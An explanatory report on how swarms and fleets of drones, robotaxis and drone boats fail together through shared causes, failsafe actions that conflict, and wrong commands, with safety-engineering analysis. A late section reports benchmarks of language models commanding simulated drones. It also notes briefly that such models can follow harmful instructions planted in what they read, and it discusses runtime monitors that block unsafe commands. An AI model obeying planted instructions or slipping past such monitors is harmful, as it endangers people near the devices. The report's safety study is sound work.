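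Amazon's ground crews normally scanned the surrounding rooftops for obstacles twice a day, in the morning and around midday. That morning they scanned at about 06:58 and found none. Construction workers put up the crane between 07:30 and 08:00, about 2 kilometres from the delivery centre. At the time of the collisions it reached about 60 metres above the ground, and the planned route was at 61 metres.

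The first drone left at 09:47:24. Its data stopped at 09:49:03, when it was about 46 metres short of the crane. The crane operator felt the impact, stopped work and was investigating when the second drone struck. That drone had left the delivery centre at 09:56:25, more than seven minutes after the first one's data stopped. At 09:58:04 it began to drop from about 61 metres to 18 metres, and four seconds later contact ended about 49 metres beyond the crane. The rapid drop fits a fall after the collision.

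Nobody was injured. Both drones suffered substantial damage, and their batteries came out and caught fire. The crane operator estimated that they hit the crane at 46 to 50 metres, lower than the flight data suggest. The NTSB records don't include a probable cause.

Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the next day and planned to resume them the day after, according to CNA's *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*. The company said it had found no problem with the drones or their supporting technology, but it added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, a US group, said that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem, FLYING reported.

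Both claims could be true if "technology" refers only to whether each part worked as designed. But the association's claim is more useful for preventing another accident, because the drones shared a route height, an inspection schedule and an obstacle-detection design. Amazon says the MK30 can avoid obstacles missing from satellite images, according to CNN's *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo in Detroit-area neighborhood*, but neither drone avoided the crane.

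When two inspections are five hours apart, an obstacle that appears at a random time between them goes unnoticed for two and a half hours on average, while drones keep flying the same route. Hourly inspections would cut the average to half an hour. Unlike the Docklands crew, Amazon also had several minutes after the first failure to stop the next drone. A rule that closes a route as soon as a drone on it stops transmitting would have kept the second drone on the ground, though it would also cause some unnecessary delays when only the radio has failed.

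### Why device-hours mislead

Operators often add up the flights or hours of all their devices to show how safe they are. Suppose a company has flown 300 ten-minute shows with 1,000 drones each, and no drone failed. It can claim 300,000 flights and 50,000 device-hours. But the shows lasted only 50 hours in total, and the company has had only 300 chances to discover a cause that would bring down a whole show.

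If such a cause strikes each show with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of getting through n shows without it is

(1 − q)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance drops to 5%. For n = 300, it is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

or about 1% per show. For large n, a good approximation is 3/n. A company with 300 perfect shows could therefore still face a disaster in one show out of 100. If it treated the 300,000 flights as independent trials, it would get an upper bound of one failure in 100,000 flights, which says nothing about a cause that affects all 1,000 drones together.

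The Docklands pilot had flown 32 training and operational shows. Even if all of them went perfectly, the upper bound on the probability of a show-wide failure would have been about 9%. The company noted in its review of the accident that the pilot had significant confidence in the fleet's reliability. Those shows were good evidence that the drones worked in ordinary conditions, but not that they could cope with wind above their limit.

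Shows also provide little evidence about causes that weren't present. If only ten of the 300 shows took place in wind close to the limit, the upper bound on the chance of failure in such wind is about 26%. Similarly, experience with the old software is weak evidence about defects introduced by an update, and 50 shows without a failure on the new version leave an upper bound of about 6%.

An average failure rate can hide a shared cause, even when the average includes failures from that cause. If a company flies 300 shows with 500 drones each and loses 427 drones in one show but none in the others, it loses an average of 1.4 drones per show. Someone who knew only this average and assumed independent failures would conclude that six spares are enough for all but about one show in 1,500, but the show that lost drones would have needed 427 spares.

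For a delivery fleet, the right unit for counting trials depends on the cause of failure. Amazon told CNN that it flies nearly 6,000 packages a day, or about 180,000 a month. That is a large number of trials for a fault in one worn motor. But a daily update sent to every drone gets only 30 trials in a month, and 30 days without a failure leave an upper bound of about 10% on the chance that an update causes one. Local weather provides more trials if the company has many bases, although one storm may cover several of them.

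Operators should therefore report the number of shows, software versions and days in difficult weather alongside the device-hours. Even then, experience alone can't demonstrate a very low risk. Showing with 95% confidence that a show-wide failure happens less than once in 10,000 shows would take about 30,000 shows without such a failure, or 82 years of nightly shows.

Operators can test for a known shared cause with far fewer drones than a full show uses. The Docklands operator now sends up individual drones to measure the wind before a show. One drone can detect excessive wind almost as well as 500 can, and if it falls, the other 499 are still on the ground. This test can't detect problems that arise only when hundreds fly together, such as an overloaded radio network, and the wind may still strengthen before the launch.

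## Emergency actions that endanger the rest of the group

A shared cause such as wind or radio interference can make hundreds of devices start their failsafe actions within seconds. Designers usually choose these actions for a single device in trouble whose neighbours still work. If the neighbours are in trouble too, a landing drone can hit another drone, and a stopped car can block the one behind it.

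| Failsafe action | What it assumes | What can happen when hundreds do it together |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | An accurate position, enough thrust for the wind and spare battery | Position errors close the gaps, and all the batteries run low at about the same time |
| Land in place | Clear air and clear ground directly below | Drones come down on other drones or on people |
| Return to launch | A free path and a free landing spot | Paths cross, and the air near the launch site fills up |
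| Cut the motors | Nobody below or downwind | Falling drones hit working ones, and some may land outside the exclusion zone |
| Stop on the road | Room for other traffic to pass, and help that comes soon | Cars block lanes, emergency vehicles and one another |

### Hovering, landing and falling

Hovering gives the crew time to think, but it drains the batteries of the whole swarm at once. The Docklands drones were designed to fly back to the launch site automatically when their batteries ran low. If a crew keeps such a swarm hovering for too long, hundreds of drones may fly back at the same time, which is what the crew was trying to avoid.

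Landing in place is most dangerous when only part of the group does it. Suppose ten drones hover directly above one another. If all ten descend at the same speed, the gaps between them stay the same until the lowest one touches down. If a fault makes just one of them land, there is a 90% chance that it has a working drone underneath it.

Cutting the motors puts more strain on the exclusion zone as the number of drones grows. The zone doesn't need to be wider for each extra drone, but the chance that at least one lands outside it rises. If one falling drone in 1,000 drifts beyond the edge, a single fall carries a risk of 0.1%. If 400 drones fall independently, the risk is

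1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

A gust that carries all the drones the same way makes their falls less independent, so they would tend to stay inside the edge or go beyond it together.

### Why the whole swarm should not return at once

According to the ATSB, crews at Docklands preferred to use the return command only for single drones or small groups. Returning the whole swarm was likely to cause several collisions, because the drones couldn't detect one another.

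Drones that return in small groups are less likely to collide than drones that return all at once, largely because fewer pairs are in the air together. A swarm of 500 drones contains 124,750 pairs, while ten groups of 50 contain 1,225 pairs each, or 12,250 in total. If any two drones that return together have a 1 in 30,000 chance of colliding (an invented figure), the crew should expect about four collisions when all 500 return at once and about 0.4 when the groups return one after another.

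Show designers can check the planned paths for conflicts before take-off, but an emergency return can start at any point in the show. This is a reason to let unaffected drones finish, as the Orlando pilot did, if they can still determine their positions and fly safely in the weather.

Different failsafe actions can also conflict. When the Docklands station lost contact with almost 400 drones, many were holding position, some were flying back, and others, mostly those with critical errors, were landing where they were. Each action may have made sense for the individual drone, but some drones were moving sideways or downwards past stationary ones in the same airspace.

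### Bringing a swarm back in stages

A crew can reduce the number of conflicts by stopping the swarm and then bringing it back in stages. It can divide the drones in three ways, and may combine them:

- **By height.** Each layer flies home at its own altitude, so paths that cross on a map don't meet in the air. The lowest layer lands first, which leaves clear air for the one above.
- **By group.** Drones that fly close together return as a formation and keep their spacing.
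- **By time slot.** Each drone or group waits for its turn, so only a few approach the landing area together.

The drones need enough battery to wait. If the crew takes a minutes to assess the problem, sends g groups at intervals of s minutes, and the last group needs r minutes to fly back and land, the recovery takes

T = a + (g − 1)s + r

Suppose a crew stops 500 Docklands drones eight minutes into a show. The batteries were designed for at least 16 minutes of show time, so about eight minutes remain. The crew assesses the situation for two minutes, then recalls the drones in ten groups of 50, one group every half minute. Each return takes one minute, so the recovery takes 2 + 4.5 + 1 = 7.5 minutes. With 1,000 drones in groups of the same size, it would take 12.5 minutes, and the last drones would run out of power in the air. The crew would have to send larger groups, shorten the intervals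 or stop the show earlier. Because each return takes twice as long as the interval, two groups are returning at any moment and need separate heights or routes.

Staged recovery also depends on communications. At Docklands, the pilot's hold command reached only the drones still connected to the station. A drone that misses its order to return keeps hovering until its battery runs low, then flies back at an unplanned time.

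Designers could avoid this by loading a return slot into each drone before take-off, so that it needs no further orders. The drones would then have to agree on the time and on whether the emergency affects all of them. Otherwise a single drone with a failing battery might wait several minutes for its turn while the air around it is empty. Slots don't help drones that can no longer determine their positions, because such drones can't follow a safe route at any time.

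### The Sydney accident of 25 May 2026

About 1,000 drones took off over Cockle Bay in Sydney's Darling Harbour at around 19:30 for *Star-Bound*, a show of up to 12 minutes at the Vivid Sydney festival. The NSW Government's *Vivid Sydney to light up Cockle Bay* had announced 22 shows over 11 nights. In Republic World's *Sydney Sky Show Spirals As 89 Drones Crash Into Cockle Bay*, a harbour worker said everything seemed normal until shortly after the first picture, when drones on the southern side of the bay began to drop into the water and more followed.

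SkyMagic, the British company that flew the show, blamed an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency", according to SBS News' *The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show*. It said the change had made the positions of some drones less accurate and that these drones had started to land automatically. Others reached the geofence, shut down their motors and fell. The company said it had not seen the problem in tests, rehearsal or pre-flight checks.

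According to a SkyMagic statement quoted in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video*, the pilots then sent a stop command that held the fleet still in the air, assessed the situation, and ordered the unaffected drones to return. The statement doesn't mention whether those drones returned in groups or all together.

The Sydney show lost 89 drones, about 9% of its fleet, compared with 85% at Docklands. The stop command may explain part of the difference, but the causes were also different. The wind at Docklands was too strong for the drones and would have kept pushing them while they hovered, whereas a Sydney drone that still had an accurate position could wait in place.

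DroneXL (2026) argued that the failsafe had worked as designed, since landing straight down over a harbour means landing in the water, and that the problem was whatever triggered it in so many drones within seconds. That is fair for most of the drones. SkyMagic's first statement, quoted by LBC (2026), said that all 89 had landed in the water, but Cove (2026), in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*, later reported that 83 had crashed into the harbour and six had come down on land or structures, including boardwalks and a bridge, where they could have hit anyone standing there.

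SkyMagic said that no drone had "escaped the safety boundary", and the festival told SBS News that, to its knowledge, none had landed outside the exclusion zone. *Earth-Bound* (Nelson, 2026) presents the company's claim alongside that of a witness who told ABC News that the drones looked "well and truly outside their flying zones" and that one fell within metres of people he was with. Republic World also quotes a second harbour worker, who saw drones hit the marina wharf and nearly strike workers.

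These accounts are compatible, because a drone that leaves its flying area may still land inside the wider exclusion zone. But if drones came down within metres of people, either people were inside the zone or its edge was very close to them, so the zone left little margin. The company's claim would also be weaker if it relied on the drones' own position records, because inaccurate positions had triggered the landings.

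Nobody was injured. SkyMagic initially saw no signs of foul play and later attributed the accident to outside interference. The company and the organisers cancelled the remaining drone shows, and the festival replaced them with fireworks. The ATSB (2026) opened a short investigation, AO-2026-080, which it expected to finish in the fourth quarter of 2026. It classified the accident partly under data-link problems, which is consistent with SkyMagic's explanation but is not a finding about the cause. The ATSB does not appear to have published a final report by early October 2026, so the operator is still the only source for that explanation.

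In their essay on the accident, which Cockerill published, Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts write that an autonomous aircraft in an emergency has to find possible landing sites, choose the least risky one and reach it safely. A swarm makes each of these tasks harder. If 89 drones independently choose the nearest clear spot, several may choose the same one.

### Driverless cars that stop together

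A car can stop without falling, so stopping looks like a safe response to almost any fault. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote employee that it can go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

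In a filing to California's transport regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 23:00. The first lights failed at about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At around 17:00, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and answers took longer. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited for answers. Waymo suspended its service at about 17:55.

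The company had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. This kind of staged recovery is easier on the road than in the air because a parked car can wait for hours.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, or SFCTA (2026), mistook stops for cars when it wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo said that its total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections successfully.

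These averages are a poor measure of the harm, which depends on where a car stops. The SFCTA reported that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. In its filing, Waymo declined to speculate about the effect on emergency crews and mentioned only two cars that the crews had moved by hand. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives apologised but would not disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

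Cars run by Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxi service stopped on major roads and elevated expressways in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. The police received the first calls at 20:57, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters (2026) reported that a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected. Some cars stood in fast lanes with their hazard lights flashing, and several rear-end collisions followed, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). Some passengers waited nearly two hours, the emergency buttons in the cars failed, and the help lines were busy. The police reported no injuries.

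Analysts quoted by TechNode suspected that a communication or software fault had triggered a "safe stop" whose designers had not allowed for a mass failure. This is plausible but unconfirmed. Chinese regulators stopped issuing new robotaxi licences in April and reviewed the whole industry. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported in July that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause.

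The collisions show that a car stopped on a fast road is not necessarily safe. Ten crews would also need more than three hours to remove 100 cars if each car took one crew 20 minutes.

### How requests for remote help pile up

A company can run a large fleet with few remote staff because cars normally ask for help at different times. Suppose 800 cars each ask once every two hours, and 20 employees each take 30 seconds to answer a request. The employees can handle 40 requests a minute and receive about seven, so cars hardly wait.

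If a power cut makes each car ask after every ten minutes of driving, the 800 cars would send about 80 requests a minute if they never had to wait. The queue then grows until enough cars are standing still to bring the requests down to what the staff can handle. While every employee is busy, the average stop lasts

W = N / C − A

where N is the number of cars, C the number of requests that the staff can answer per minute, and A the average driving time between requests. Here W = 800 / 40 − 10 = 10 minutes. Each car drives for ten minutes and then stands for ten, so about 400 cars are stationary at any moment. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how staff who were mostly idle in the morning can leave half a fleet stranded in the evening.

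The formula still omits how a waiting car slows the vehicles behind it, which can cause new requests. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. Staff who answer requests in the order they arrive could waste time on a car that others are still blocking.

Emergency services also had to wait. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The city's emergency department called the line 31 times, its director said in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A California law that took effect in July 2026 requires companies to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds. Companies can easily meet that target on a quiet day, so regulators should check compliance during a surge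 in calls.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that its cars request confirmation less often. In the example, if each car sent a request after every 30 minutes of driving instead of every ten, requests would drop to about 27 a minute and the long queue would disappear without extra staff. But each confirmation was also a check on the car's decision, so with fewer of them, safety at dark intersections depends more on the software.

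Drone crews face the same bottleneck when a pilot has to handle failures one at a time. The Docklands pilot had to send back any drone whose autopilot failed, and had never seen more than one such failure at a time. That evening, up to ten appeared together. If each order took ten seconds, the last drone would have waited about a minute and a half, but the station began to lose most of the swarm about 40 seconds after the first of these failures appeared.

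### Testing the action on the whole group

Crews mostly see failsafe actions one at a time, which makes the actions look safer than they are. Suppose each drone in a show of 1,000 makes an emergency landing because of its own fault on one flight in 10,000, and a shared cause makes 500 drones land together once in 1,000 shows. Individual faults then cause an average of 0.1 emergency landings per show, and the shared cause adds 0.5. Mass landings occur in about 1% of the shows with any emergency landing but account for 83% of all emergency landings. Over 300 shows, the crew would see about 30 isolated landings and have only a 26% chance of seeing a mass landing.

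A designer should therefore test each failsafe action on the whole group, with many devices triggering it at once. Simulation is the practical way to start, because nobody wants to drop 500 drones to see what happens. The test should vary at least these conditions:

- The share of devices that trigger the action, from one to all of them. For landing in place, the worst case may lie in between.
- The moment at which it starts, including the densest picture of a show or the evening rush hour.
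- The faults that would come with it, such as wrong positions, strong wind or a lost radio link.
- The other failsafe actions under way at the same time.

The simulation results should include the number of collisions, the devices that end up outside the exclusion zone, the longest wait for help and the battery charge left at the end. Flights with a few drones can then check the simulator's assumptions about braking, drift and descent. They can't replace the simulator, because a test with ten drones, like the one before the Docklands show, involves only 45 pairs of drones that could collide.

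A company with driverless cars can replay a real power cut in simulation and have its remote staff handle the cars' requests for help. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a failure like San Francisco's, regulators should demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test because it could damage roads and cut the mobile network as well as the power, leaving the cars unable to ask for help.

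## Wrong commands and unforeseen group behaviour

Failsafe actions start when a device detects a fault, but a group can also cause harm when every motor, sensor and radio link works and there is no fault to detect. The operator may have entered the wrong destination, or rules that make sense for one robot may combine into behaviour that nobody planned.

Car makers have a standard for such cases, ISO 21448. It covers hazards that a system's normal functions can create even when nothing has broken, according to *A Zero-Trust Approach to Autonomic Swarm Security, Resilience, and Safety*, a proposal from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi. For swarms, TII cites researchers at the University of Bristol, who observed that existing standards deal with robots individually and need to cover group behaviour.

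### Why redundancy helps a wrong command

Instructions can be wrong in several ways. If a delivery company's software is set to optimise only for speed, it will send drones over a school playground whenever that route is shortest. A map may lack a new crane, as in Tolleson, or the crew may put the centre of a drone show in the wrong place, as in Orlando. An intruder who gets into the ground control station can send commands that look exactly like the operator's.

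Redundancy makes the group more likely to carry out such commands. Suppose that four robots have to move a heavy container together and that each has a 0.9 probability of getting through the shift. If someone has entered the wrong bay as the destination and people are working there, two spare robots raise the chance that the container arrives among them from 66% to 98%, the same increase as in the earlier four-robot job.

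In general, if c is the probability that a command is wrong and R the probability that the group carries out its commands, a wrong command takes effect with probability

c × R

Spare devices push R towards 1, so only a lower c reduces the risk. Voting doesn't help either, because three computers that all receive the same wrong destination produce matching outputs, and the voter detects no error.

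Digital signatures can stop a stranger from forging commands, but they cannot stop an operator from sending a wrong command by mistake or an intruder from using the operator's stolen key. ASSURE's *Best Engineering Practices for Automated Systems* (2025), an FAA-sponsored university report, concludes that cyber-attacks have significantly greater effects in swarms. One likely reason is that a single station often commands every device. At Docklands, one order to hold position reached all the drones that were still connected.

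### The US Navy's drone boats

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an unmanned boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the unmanned boat's engine started. The unmanned boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. A Navy spokesperson blamed an "inadvertent command", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. Rescuers recovered the support boat's captain, who declined medical attention.

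The Navy halted the exercise for a safety review and added new procedures, but it didn't answer DefenseScoop's question about whether the command came from a person or a malfunction. In either case, the command would not have started the engine if the crew had physically disconnected the starter for the tow.

In July, during another test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit its side, jumped over its deck and crashed back into the water, as Reuters reported in August 2025 after obtaining videos. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) reported that the second boat approached at high speed while the first drifted. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies.

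One anonymous person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external control software. The Navy and both companies declined to comment. If this account is right, neither accident resulted solely from working parts following a wrong command. But engineers can easily miss a mismatch between two programs when they test each one separately, because both may meet their own specifications.

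The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats, two people told Reuters. L3Harris defended the safety of its software, and no public finding links the software to the accidents. In June 2026 the US Government Accountability Office released an unclassified version of a 2025 report on the Navy's autonomous systems. The office said the Navy must improve how it develops them (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says*).

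The Navy is expanding the boats' role anyway, Seck (2026) reported in October in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*. Civilian rules are also at an early stage. The US Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned Autonomous and Remote Control Operations* notes that the new international safety code for autonomous ships is voluntary, covers international cargo ships, and doesn't directly apply to the unmanned vessels addressed in the guidance.

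### Where a barrier works whatever the command

A fence stops a robot equally well whether its controller has failed, its map is wrong or an intruder is steering it. Inside an enclosed area, physical barriers protect well against wrong commands, as long as they are strong enough. A wrong command can strain a fence more than a fault would, because it can send many robots to the same spot. If each robot pushes with 500 newtons, the fence must withstand 5,000 newtons when ten push together.

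Barriers offer less protection when devices have to work among people. A driverless taxi must stop beside its passengers, and no fence can separate it from everyone crossing the street. A support boat has to come close to the boat it tows. Designers of such devices have to rely more on low speed, low mass and independent cut-offs.

A dangerous load can also defeat a barrier that would stop the device itself. In July 2026 the US Navy drove a drone boat with an explosive warhead into a decommissioned warship during an exercise, leaving a substantial hole at the waterline, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026). The boat was a variant of the BlackSea model in the 2025 collision. It hit its intended target, but it would have hit the wrong one just as reliably if it had been given the wrong target. One kilogram of TNT releases about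 4.2 million joules, some 21,000 times the kinetic energy of a 1 kg drone at 20 m/s, so a net that catches the drone does little against such a load.

A barrier also loses its value if the group can open it. Warehouse robots may have to pass through a door to load lorries. If the program that directs them also controls the door, one wrong command can open it and send them through. A designer can instead build a short passage with two doors and wire them so that only one can open at a time. Separate sensors would keep the outer door shut while anyone is behind it.

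### Behaviour that nobody specified

Engineers call behaviour emergent when it arises from the interactions of many devices. Herd, Luck and colleagues point out in *Approximate verification of swarm-based systems* (2015) that such behaviour can't, by definition, be reduced to the properties of the individual devices. An engineer can therefore know every rule in each device and still not foresee what the group will do.

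Suppose warehouse robots follow two rules: take the shortest route, and stop 1 metre from any person. A worker bends down to pick up a dropped parcel at a busy crossing, and robots arrive from all sides and stop. If each is 75 centimetres wide, six of them can form a ring around the worker with gaps of about 35 centimetres. Every robot has obeyed both rules, but the worker can't easily get out, which would be dangerous in a fire.

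Testing may not reveal such cases. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, concludes that tests and simulations alone can't ensure that autonomous robots behave correctly. It recommends adding formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system meets its specification. One such method is model checking, in which a program checks every state that a simplified model of the system can reach.

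The number of possible states grows very quickly with the size of the group. If one robot can be in 100 different states, ten robots have up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, combinations. Checking all of them at a billion per second would take about 3,000 years. Engineers therefore simplify the model further or check a random sample of runs, so they may miss a rare combination.

In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues combine a formal model of the whole swarm with simulations at several levels of detail. If the model predicts that robots never block an exit but a detailed simulation shows them doing so, engineers know the model has left something out. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence, since both may omit the same thing. A formal proof also covers only the properties someone thought to specify, so a proof that robots never touch a person wouldn't rule out the ring.

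### Runtime assurance

Engineers can't find every problem before deployment, so they may add a check that works during operation. In runtime assurance, a simple monitor supervises a complex controller and can hand over to a simple backup. TII's *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance* traces the idea to research around 2000 on using simple software to keep complex software under control. For a drone that approaches a boundary, it could work like this:

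1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as to continue at 10 m/s.
2. The monitor calculates where the drone would be at the next check and whether the backup controller could still stop it inside the boundary from there.
3. If it could, the command goes to the motors.
4. If it couldn't, the monitor blocks the command and the backup controller brakes.
5. The complex controller regains control only once the drone has room to spare, so that control doesn't keep switching back and forth.

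The monitor has to switch while the drone is still at least

s = v(T + τ) + v² / (2a) + e

from the boundary. Here v is the drone's speed, T the time between checks, τ the delay before braking starts, a the deceleration and e the largest position error. With v = 10 m/s, T = 0.1 s, τ = 0.2 s, a = 4 m/s² and e = 1 metre, s is 3 + 12.5 + 1 = 16.5 metres. If a tailwind reduces the deceleration to 3 m/s², the drone needs 20.7 metres, and a monitor that doesn't allow for the wind lets it cross the boundary by about 4 metres.

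The monitor doesn't have to analyse how the complex controller reached its decision, so it can supervise a neural network such as the MIT controller, which nobody has been able to verify fully. But it needs the drone's true position and speed, its braking ability in current conditions, and the correct boundary. In Orlando, a monitor that used the misplaced geofence would have checked every command against the wrong line. It would have needed a separately surveyed boundary. Position data should also come from a source independent of the one the controller uses.

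Designers also have to decide which harm the monitor should prevent. TII cites the Docklands accident as a reason for better runtime assurance and remarks that it is common sense not to land an electric drone in water. For the people on the jetties, however, the water was the best place for a failing drone to land. A monitor that steered drones away from the harbour to protect the drones could have sent them towards spectators. A more useful monitor would have compared the measured wind with the drones' 8 m/s limit and kept the swarm over the launch site.

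### What a limit on each device can miss

Monitors can approve every command in a fleet and still allow a hazard. Suppose that a delivery drone may cross a playground only if its chance of crashing there is below one in a million per flight, and that every drone is just under this limit. If the fastest route for 1,000 flights a day crosses the same playground, there will be a crash there about once every 1,000 days on average. No individual monitor detects this risk, because none of them counts the other drones' flights.

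The fleet needs a shared limit, such as a maximum number of flights over the playground each day. Someone has to decide in advance that this total matters, and every drone needs an up-to-date count. If the count comes from a central computer, a fault in that computer can affect every drone. Drones that lose contact with the computer have to treat the playground as closed.

Each robot in the ring around the worker would also pass its own check, because its monitor measures only its own distance from the worker. A group monitor could require a clear path from every person to an exit, but it would need the positions of all the robots and people and would have to choose which robot backs away first. ASSURE's report includes work on distributed monitoring, which divides such checks among several devices so that the checks don't all depend on one computer.

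### Language models that command a swarm

Some researchers want operators to describe a task in ordinary language and leave the details to a language model. Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, tested six models from 2025 with ten simulated drones. The model read the drones' positions and other data, sent commands such as "take off" or "fly to this point", and used the results to choose its next step. No person intervened during a mission, and each model had ten attempts at each of these:

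- **Area coverage.** The drones had to spread out over an area of 400 by 300 metres. Planning software worked out the positions on request.
- **Star formation.** The drones had to form a star, with positions assigned so that their paths were long and likely to cross.
- **Irrigation.** The drones had to collect readings from four ground sensors, and the model had to turn on the water only if average humidity was low or the temperature was high.

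The drones also had to finish on the ground with their motors off. In the first two missions, any collision counted as a failure.

| Model | Area coverage | Star formation | Irrigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70% | 0% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| GPT 5.2 | 20% | 60% | 40% |

Two lighter models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 8B, never completed the irrigation mission. With only ten attempts, even GLM's perfect score is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26%. Newer models may do better.

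Many runs failed because the model ended the mission before all the drones had landed and switched off. GPT 5.2 reached the planned positions in several coverage runs but often left out landing and switching off. It succeeded every time without the planning software, which Iannoli and colleagues attribute to its difficulty in using the planner. But they also judged those runs far more leniently, requiring only one drone to take off and land inside the area without any collisions, so the two scores can't show that GPT flew better without the planner.

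The irrigation mission produced valid but wrong commands. GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 collected all the readings in 90% of runs but made the right decision in only 40%. GPT tended to turn on the water when it wasn't needed, and DeepSeek tended to leave it off when it was needed. A second valve would have made GPT's wrong command more likely to take effect.

In the star mission, GPT had three collisions in ten runs and GLM had two. The awkward paths probably led to more collisions than an ordinary mission would, although the simulated weather was calm. When the software detected that a model was about to stop too early or was making no progress, it added a reminder to check the drones and finish the job. These reminders helped, but a model may not follow them, whereas a runtime monitor can block a command. The software also rejected malformed commands, such as a take-off without a positive height,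 but it would have accepted a well-formed command to fly to the wrong place.

*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) reports better results for an easier task, in which 22 models commanded a single simulated drone. Most completed the ordinary missions nearly every time, but half of the models had only one attempt at each. One mission required the system to prevent a dangerous flight, and the main score counted this as a success if either of the system's two layers prevented it. This is a sensible way to judge the whole system, but it doesn't show how often the model alone would have prevented the flight. Language models can also follow harmful instructions planted in the material they read, which is another reason to put limits outside the model.

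Giving each device its own language model has proved harder than having one model direct the group. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found only rudimentary coordination when each model was limited to local observation and communication. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) reviews early trials in which some robots drifted towards the middle of the group instead of spreading out around a perimeter. Later systems did better when robots repeatedly adjusted their plans to those of their neighbours.

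According to the same review, the most successful systems for controlling formations use a language model to write a plan or program, which faster conventional software then carries out. In *SkySim* (2026), for example, the model does the high-level planning, while a simple program keeps the drones apart by treating them as if they repelled one another. This division prevents slow or careless planning from causing collisions between drones, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal, such as flying to the wrong field.

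### The checklist and the proposed monitors

Hunt and Hauert at Bristol propose ten questions that engineers should answer satisfactorily before they deploy a swarm. Such a checklist can expose a hazard while the design is still easy to change, but it prevents harm only if an unsatisfactory answer stops the deployment. At Docklands, the pilot's answer of "terrified" did not stop the deployment. Hunt and Hauert call their list preliminary. They based it on earlier research into faulty robots, interaction between people and swarms, and security, rather than on a comparison of swarms with and without the checklist.

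Hauert and other researchers later developed a fuller process, *AERoS* (2023), which adapts guidance on machine learning to emergent behaviour. Engineers who follow it build a safety argument, with evidence from each stage between the first requirements and deployment. One stage models the behaviour of the group, so the process is more likely than a checklist to reveal something like the ring of robots. The researchers explored it with a swarm that runs a public cloakroom. This one case shows how engineers could apply the process, but not how many hazards it would miss.

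TII's secure runtime assurance adds monitoring in each drone, in a more capable drone that collects data from its neighbours, and in the ground control station. This could reveal a group hazard that no single drone can detect. But its four grades of severity measure the threat to the mission, so a drone that drifts towards a bystander without endangering the mission could receive the lowest grade, although it should receive the highest. The ground control station can also override the drones in situations they can't recover from. A mistake or an intruder there could therefore defeat the monitoring in the drones, so limits that protect people should stay in force whatever commands the station sends.

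TII's zero-trust proposal would have drones check one another's data and behaviour. If one drone behaved erratically, a lead drone could take control and keep it from crashing into a crowd. These checks could catch a false command sent to one drone, but if the whole swarm has received the same wrong map, the drones will confirm one another's mistake. TII is still developing testbeds to study how swarms behave during failures and attacks, so its two proposals are more useful for deciding what to test than as evidence that a swarm is safe.
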